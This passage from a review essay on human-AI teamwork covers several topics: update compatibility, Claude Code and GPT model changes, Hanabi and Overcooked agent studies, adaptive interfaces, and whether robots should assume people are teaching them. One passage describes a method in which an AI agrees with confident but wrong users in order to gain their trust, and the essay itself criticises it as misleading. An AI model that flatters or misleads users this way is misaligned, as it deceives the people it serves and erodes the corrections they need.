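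Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). But its mistakes followed a pattern, such as being wrong about every blue square. A worker who noticed the pattern could accept all its other answers and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For some workers, Marvin's remaining mistakes fit the old pattern but were now limited to small blue squares, and these teams did better than before. For others, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right. Because these workers had to learn a new pattern, their teams did worse than teams whose Marvin had never improved.

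To see why from the payoffs, suppose that in the incompatible case Marvin makes all its mistakes on objects where the worker has learned to trust it.

| Average earnings per object after the update | Mistakes within the old pattern | All mistakes in new places |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker keeps the old expectations** | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| **Worker learns the new pattern** | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |

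The more accurate Marvin is worth at most 0.2 cents more per object, while an outdated expectation costs 3 cents. Over the remaining 75 objects, the incompatible update pays off only if the worker learns the new pattern within four objects. Much of the cost of an outdated expectation comes from the large penalty for a wrong answer, which the researchers chose to imitate high-stakes decisions. With a penalty of 4 cents instead of 16, the worker with outdated expectations would still earn 2 cents.

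### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what people have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

One example is a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The old version is 95 percent accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The new version is 98 percent accurate but makes mistakes with elderly patients.

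Suppose there are 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old version of the AI makes 50 mistakes, all with younger patients, and the doctor catches them because she checks those cases herself. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but all are with elderly patients, whose cases she doesn't check, so she misses every one. The team's errors rise from 0 to 20 even though the AI makes fewer mistakes.

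The compatibility score in this example is high, at 930/950 or 0.98, but it counts every new error equally, whether or not the doctor would catch it. If the 20 new errors had fallen on younger patients whom the old version got right, the doctor would have caught them all and the score would have been the same. Bansal and colleagues' stricter concept, local compatibility, requires that an update add no errors where a particular user trusts the AI. A developer with many users may not know where each of them trusts it.

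Ordinary training does little to keep updates compatible with earlier versions. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. Accuracy improved every time, but the compatibility score, the share of the old classifier's correct predictions that the new one also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The training data grew 25-fold, so more routine updates may do less damage.

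Their remedy, which they also present in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), is to change what the new version learns to minimize:

*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + *λD*,

where *L* is the usual loss and *D* is the same loss counted only on cases that the old version got right. An error on one of those cases therefore weighs 1 + *λ* times as much as any other. Raising *λ* at first improved compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but the cost grew as compatibility approached its maximum. The workers never used a classifier retrained this way, so the experiments don't show how much it would help a team.

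*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user. Choosing the best version of the method for each user improved the trade-off by an average of 12.7 percent, but results varied widely, and some versions made it worse on average. The "users" in one test were groups of records with labels such as "husband" and "own child", so this doesn't show that personalized updates match what real people expect.

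### Assistants that change while people use them

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, over about six weeks in 2026. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because at the high setting the program sometimes took so long that it seemed frozen. On March 26, it released a change with a bug that kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the assistant seem forgetful. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered performance by 3 percent on one of its tests.

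Users noticed that something was wrong but had little chance of working out what. The changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic itself had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation. Many people suspected that the company had deliberately weakened the model to save money or computing power, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic denied this. Fortune (2026) reported that since February the model had also been adjusting its amount of reasoning to each task. A poor answer could therefore come from the new default, the bug, this adjustment or the difficulty of the task.

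Anthropic explained the lower default inside the program, then added startup notices and a more visible way to change the setting, but most users stayed on medium. Some may have been content with it, while Fortune reported that Pro subscribers using the desktop version couldn't change it. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7. Users got back the behavior they expected, presumably along with some of the long waits that had led Anthropic to lower the default.

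Replacing a whole model can undo more of what people have learned. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT, some users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found that people had learned the old model's quirks, worked out elaborate prompts, and built work processes around its outputs. Some said that losing it without notice hurt their business. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) adds that the movement was also about changes to GPT-4o while it was still in service.

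These protests don't show how common the problem was. *Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* (2025) analyzed comments about GPT models and found that 2.23 percent explicitly mentioned disappointed expectations, with phrases such as "used to work better." The average sentiment score fell only from 0.479 to 0.435 after GPT-5's release (p = .031).

People also welcome some updates. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyzed 668,000 Reddit posts from late 2022 to the end of 2025. After Anthropic's releases, the share of positive posts rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points and the share of negative posts fell by 4.4. The changes for OpenAI were under one point, with a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1. However, posts are poor evidence of how well people work with a model. Someone may resent losing a familiar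 model and still get more done with the new one, or may enjoy a new model without noticing its new mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues mention Tesla's over-the-air updates to Autopilot as a case like the doctor's. Such updates may also leave people outside the car with outdated expectations. A Tesla owner can at least read about an update, but a pedestrian who has learned how readily these cars give way can't tell that the software changed overnight.

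### Partners that people misread from the start

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players stack cards by color in rising order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees their partner's cards but not their own. They can communicate only through a limited number of hints, each identifying all the partner's cards of one color or number. A good player therefore infers a lot from their partner's choice of hint.

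Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two agents. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, while Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning with a method meant to prevent private conventions. Neither agent was updated between games, so a change in the agent could not have caused any misunderstanding.

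The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = .71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it more reliable, and felt that they understood it better and it understood them better. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

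Siu and colleagues point out that Other-Play's training assumes a partner who has also trained to coordinate with strangers, whereas human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterward. Some versions of Other-Play also use a color hint to mean "discard your fifth card," which a person could learn only through long observation. The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Other-Play may have violated more of the experienced players' expectations because they had firmer ideas of what a hint should mean.

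A larger study by Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight agents with 241 people. With a randomly playing agent excluded, the team's score explained only about 4 percent of the variation in how people rated the teamwork. Participants could press a button to flag a questionable move, and 43 percent of the card plays they flagged involved cards already known to be unplayable. Such moves were rare, but they seem to have damaged people's opinion of an agent.

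The 2025 study also included agents trained by off-belief learning, a possible remedy for misreading. At the lowest level, the agent acts only on what the cards and hints literally reveal. At each higher level, it assumes that its partner plays like an agent one level below. These agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings.

| Agent | Average score with its own copy | Average score with other kinds of agent |
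|---|---|---|
| **Other-Play** | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| **Off-belief, level 1** | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| **Off-belief, level 4** | 24.2 | 13.5 |

Avoiding arbitrary conventions lowered the level-1 agent's score when it played with a copy of itself, but not the level-4 agent's. Both agents did worse than Other-Play when paired with unfamiliar AI partners. A developer who judged the agents only by their play with other AI systems would have chosen Other-Play, which people liked less.

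People may sometimes behave differently just because they believe their partner is an AI. In Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. In twelve teams, two members thought the third, "Alice," was an AI, though she was an expert human. These teams passed significantly fewer rings than ten teams of three beginners who knew their teammates were human. People flying with Alice moved their controls more and talked less, although Alice acted about as often as a human beginner.

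This suggests people were compensating for faults they only imagined. But the partners differed in skill and manner as well as label, so belief may not explain the whole gap. The gap was also significant only in the second and third sessions. If it came only from a mistaken first impression, we would expect it to shrink as people got to know Alice.

People may also misjudge an AI by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure of the answer. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model a person who keeps their own answer when confident. When unsure, the person accepts the AI's answer with probability *r*, the share of confident cases in which the AI agreed with them. In this model, an AI that corrects a confident person makes that person less likely to accept its answer when they are unsure and need help.

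Suppose a person answering yes-or-no questions is confident half the time, and is right in 80 percent of the confident cases and 60 percent of the rest. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time, with errors independent of the person's, agrees with them in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of the confident cases. The person uses that agreement rate to decide how often to follow the AI when unsure, and otherwise keeps their own answer. They therefore follow it in 74 percent of the unsure cases, and the team is right 81 percent of the time. If the AI always agreed with them when they were confident, they would always follow it when unsure, and the team would be right 85 percent of the time.

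Amin and colleagues put this into practice with two models, one trained to agree with people and one trained to help where they are weak, and a rule for switching between them. In simulations of human behavior based on real accuracy and confidence data, this raised team accuracy by up to 9 percent over a standard AI. The drawback is that the AI agrees with people who are confident but wrong. This doesn't lower accuracy in the simulations, which assume that confident people never take the AI's advice, but real people sometimes do and would lose those corrections. The method also earns trust by misleading people about how often the AI's best prediction matches their answer.

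### Expecting the AI to adapt further than it does

Someone who knows that an AI adapts may still expect it to adapt faster than it does. Suppose a person and an AI have both played B for 20 rounds of the A/B game, and the person switches to A, expecting the AI to follow soon. If the AI best-responds to the person's whole record, it will switch only after 13 rounds of A. If the person gives up after five rounds, they will have lost 30 points and may conclude that the AI can't change.

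One player in the 2021 Hanabi study gave up on Other-Play in a similar way after it failed to act on several hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away." People who played with the Overcooked agents that ignored most of their hand-overs had a similar reason to stop trying.

One remedy is to make the AI adapt by a rule simple enough for people to learn. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 23 people using a modified Microsoft Word. The program showed them a button to find, usually hidden in a menu. An extra toolbar held copies of eight buttons, including the right one either 50 or 70 percent of the time. These were the eight most recently used buttons in the predictable version and changed at random in the other.

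| Toolbar | Time to finish | Used when it held the right button | "I knew when it would have what I needed" (1–7) | Frustration (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random, 50% accurate** | 196 s | 69% | 1.95 | 4.23 |
| **Recent buttons, 50% accurate** | 199 s | 73% | 3.24 | 3.50 |
| **Random, 70% accurate** | 176 s | 89% | 2.64 | 2.55 |
| **Recent buttons, 70% accurate** | 177 s | 84% | 4.24 | 2.73 |

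People often assumed that even the random toolbar was trying to guess what they needed. The simple rule gave them a better idea of what to expect and a stronger sense of control. It didn't make them significantly faster, but higher accuracy did. Giving up 20 points of accuracy for predictability would slow people down by 13 percent (199 seconds instead of 176), and they would find the toolbar less useful and more frustrating.

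The random toolbar could still help because people didn't need to know which buttons it would show, only how often it was worth checking. They judged this well, estimating its accuracy at 50 and 69 percent on average. A wrong guess also wasted only a glance, since every button was still in its usual place, whereas a wrong guess about Marvin lost four times what a right one earned. Menus that rearrange themselves don't keep items in their usual places, and Findlater and Gajos (2009) note in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* that such menus can slow people down even when they move the most-used items within easier reach.

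## Whether teams do better when the human also models the AI

To test whether people do better with a more accurate model of their AI partner, researchers can keep the AI the same and give only some participants information about it.

### Displaying the agent's next moves

In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this test in Overcooked. Most trained agents have no plan to show, because their networks produce one action at a time. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict an agent's next three moves from its recent play. Arrows and icons on the kitchen floor showed people where the agent would probably go. Unlike legible motion, which conveys similar information through the movement itself, this method leaves the agent's behavior unchanged.

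The study divided 87 people into three groups, with one seeing these predictions, one seeing random predictions and one seeing none. Everyone played in five kitchens, once with a self-play agent and once with a Fictitious Co-Play agent. The real predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens compared with no display. Random predictions did not help, so the improvement wasn't caused by the arrows themselves.

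The exception was a kitchen where one player naturally fills the pots and the other serves, so their paths hardly cross. The network predicted about 80 percent of the agents' moves correctly there, yet in another kitchen it helped despite predicting only 60 percent of the self-play agent's moves. The benefit seems to have depended more on whether people had anything to learn from the predictions than on how accurate they were, although one exception is little evidence for this.

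People who saw the real predictions felt better able to tell what the agent intended. They were no more satisfied with the agent, and they hardly noticed that the team had become more efficient.

### Announcing what the agent intends

An agent that chooses among named subtasks can announce its choice. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played four short games of Counter Circuit with such an agent. The agent announced its subtasks in text, announced them aloud, or stayed silent.

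Pairs averaged 114 points with announcements and 125 without, but the difference was not significant (p = .136). Scores rose by 9.3 points per game with announcements and 4.6 without (p = .087), which the researchers take as a hint that announcements speed up learning. But these averages imply that the announcement groups started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind, so they may only have been catching up.

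Spoken announcements also weakened people's bond with the agent, which they rated 3.2 out of 7 when it spoke, 4.3 when it used text and 4.7 when it was silent. The agent chose its subtask again at every timestep, so it often dropped what it had just announced. One participant noticed that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C."

The predictions in the 2024 study came from a network trained on what agents actually did next, so they could account for such changes of plan. That may explain the study's better result, but its games also ran at half the speed, and its arrows appeared where people were already looking. In the 2026 study, some people didn't notice the text at the bottom of the screen until the last game.

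Information about an AI also takes attention away from the task. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), people built a house in Minecraft with an AI that gathered materials. In the first experiment, with 48 participants, explanations of the AI's decision rules improved people's understanding of it. In the second, novices performed better with short explanations, but experts performed worse with explanations than without them.

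### Showing people what the AI believes about them

An AI can also reveal its guess about the person's goal. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this in a game where a person walks to one of four work stations and an AI has to bring the right tool. The AI must infer the person's chosen station from their steps.

Some of the 279 people in the analysis could always see which stations the AI still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and the rest never saw it. The three groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps they needed (p = .965), the time they took (p = .928), their satisfaction (p = .11) or their workload (p = .235).

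The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that sharing beliefs "boosts collaboration perception." The evidence for this is written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. For example, 36 percent of people without the display described being confused by the AI, and 49 percent of those who always had it described trying to influence the AI. The display may have helped people understand their partner, but their satisfaction ratings don't confirm that the collaboration felt better.

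The display may have added little because the AI's reasoning was simple. Whenever the person stepped away from a station, the AI cut that station's probability to a twentieth of its value and rescaled the rest. With two equally likely stations, a single step away from one would raise the other's probability from 50 to 95.2 percent, just above the AI's threshold for setting off, so people could tell what it believed from where it went.

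### When both sides model each other

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, varied whether the AI modeled its human partner. People made burgers with an agent based on the language model GPT-4o mini. In one version, the agent regularly wrote itself a summary of the person's habits and plans and adjusted its play accordingly. In the other, it wrote no summary, so only the human modeled their partner, which is the reverse of one-sided adaptation.

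The researchers also varied who could send messages. The 68 people in the analysis played three games with each version of the agent. The table gives the average of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | Agent doesn't model the person | Agent models the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 177 | 181 |
| **Only the person** | 176 | 169 |
| **Only the agent** | 169 | 170 |
| **Both** | 164 | 165 |

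Modeling the person did not significantly change the score, but people felt better understood by the agent that modeled them (p < .001, a small to moderate effect) and found it very slightly easier to understand. Nobody had told them how the two versions differed.

Messages seem to have hurt performance overall. Scores were highest when neither partner could send them and lowest when both could. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, and most who received them found them hard to follow while cooking. Pairs came closest to full mutual modeling when the agent modeled the person and also told them its plans, but these pairs scored no better than those whose agent did neither.

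This is a weak test of what modeling a partner can achieve. The agent revised its summary only every 75 timesteps in a 500-step game, and hand-written rules handled its routine play in both versions. In a preliminary test with a rule-based partner, the agent averaged 136 with the summaries and 115.5 without them. With ten games per version and such variable scores, the p-value for that difference is about .12, though Zhang and colleagues call the result conclusive. The summaries may not have made the agent much better at adapting to any partner.

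### Should the AI assume that the person is modeling it?

An AI that learns what people want by watching them has to decide how much to infer from their actions. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a literal person, who only does the task, from a pedagogic person, who acts to teach a watching robot and so needs some model of how it learns. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

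Suppose a robot wants to learn whether people may walk on the grass. If they may, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it's fine. If they may not, both use the pavement. The robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

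A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass. That conclusion is too strong if the person was only walking and not trying to teach. A literal robot, in contrast, learns too little from a teacher.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any common-payoff game, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person:

1. A pedagogic person has adjusted their behavior to help a literal robot. With that robot, they do at least as well as a literal person would.
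2. A literal robot is the best response to a literal person. With that person, it does at least as well as a pedagogic robot would.
3. Two literal partners therefore score somewhere between the two mismatched pairs, or level with one of them.

The proof ranks the mismatched pairs, but it doesn't show which wrong assumption loses more reward compared with the correct one. Suppose both partners get 10 if the robot crosses permitted grass, 0 if it crosses forbidden grass and 3 if it takes the pavement. After seeing someone on the pavement, a pedagogic robot takes the pavement too, while a literal robot still crosses the grass because a one-third chance of 10 is worth slightly more than a certain 3.

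| Average payoff | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 5 | 5 |
| **Pedagogic robot** | 4.75 | 6.5 |

The ranking holds, but mistaking a literal person for a teacher lowers the result by only 0.25, while mistaking a teacher for a literal person lowers it by 1.5. A robot in this situation should therefore assume the person is teaching if more than one person in seven teaches. Assuming the person is literal is safer only in that its worst result is never lower than the worst result of assuming they are teaching.

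The evidence from real people favors the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used recordings of 60 people moving through a grid in which some tile colors lost the player points. One group simply played. The other group, the teachers, knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The literal robot worked out which colors lost points significantly more accurately from the teachers than the pedagogic robot did from the players. Even with the teachers, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal one.

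One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model described only 70 percent of the teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mix of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so the mix can't be the whole explanation.

A better model of people might not fix this. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions more accurately and still be worse at inferring their goals. Some actions already reveal the goal, so the robot learns nothing new from predicting them better.

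An AI can rely on people's understanding more safely when it knows what they have been told. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) briefed 114 people on some of the problems to come, then had them monitor four drones. One voice assistant described each problem in full until its speaking time ran out. The other shortened alerts that people should understand from the briefing, for example saying "battery low" without naming the drone.

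People caught 85.8 percent of problems with the second assistant and 78.5 percent with the first (p = .003). They also rated the second assistant helpful in more scenes (93 percent, compared with 84 percent). They responded correctly to 95.3 percent of its shortened alerts and 97.9 percent of its full ones. The benefit came mainly in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems. In those scenes, people caught 86.0 percent of problems with the second assistant and 74.5 percent with the first, because the second assistant used the time it saved by shortening alerts to mention problems the briefing had left out.

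The second assistant also chose which problems to mention and when, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of shorter alerts. It had exact information about what each briefing contained, but Das and colleagues point out that a deployed system would have to estimate what people know and would sometimes be wrong. People needed only to remember the briefing, which is much less demanding than working out how the assistant reasons.

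### Where the person's model matters most

Apart from the comparison of five kitchens, these experiments provide little evidence about which tasks benefit most from the human having a better model of the AI. Combining their results is also risky. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers into five types of team and questioned whether findings about one type apply to the others.

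The best-supported explanation is that information about the AI helps when people can't get it by watching, though this is inferred from two very different games. Displaying the agent's next moves helped in kitchens where people couldn't easily guess its route, while displaying a belief that people could read from the AI's movements made no measurable difference.

None of these studies tested irreversible moves, but simple arithmetic suggests they matter. Suppose a person earns 10 points for matching the AI's choice and guesses it correctly half the time, or 80 percent of the time with a display. In a single round, with no chance to correct a wrong guess, the display raises the average score from 5 to 8. Over 20 rounds in which the AI always repeats its first choice, the person can match it from the second round on, so the display raises the average total only from 195 to 198.

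People also have trouble learning about rare failures by watching an AI. If it fails once in 100 uses, a person has a 61 percent chance of seeing no failure in the first 50. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a simple model on an AI's mistakes to warn people where the AI was likely to be wrong. Such insights improved people's income predictions and helped them judge when to trust the AI. The same approach might help in joint tasks, though the warnings would need revising after every update to the AI. Training an agent with partners who adapt, as Biswas and colleagues did, wouldn't show people where it fails.

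Under time pressure, people have more to gain from being told what the AI will do because they have little time to watch it, but they also have less time to take in the message. The drone study shows that short alerts can work under pressure, while the burger study suggests that messages can be a burden. Explaining the AI before the task begins would avoid dividing people's attention, but none of these experiments compared that with explaining it during play.
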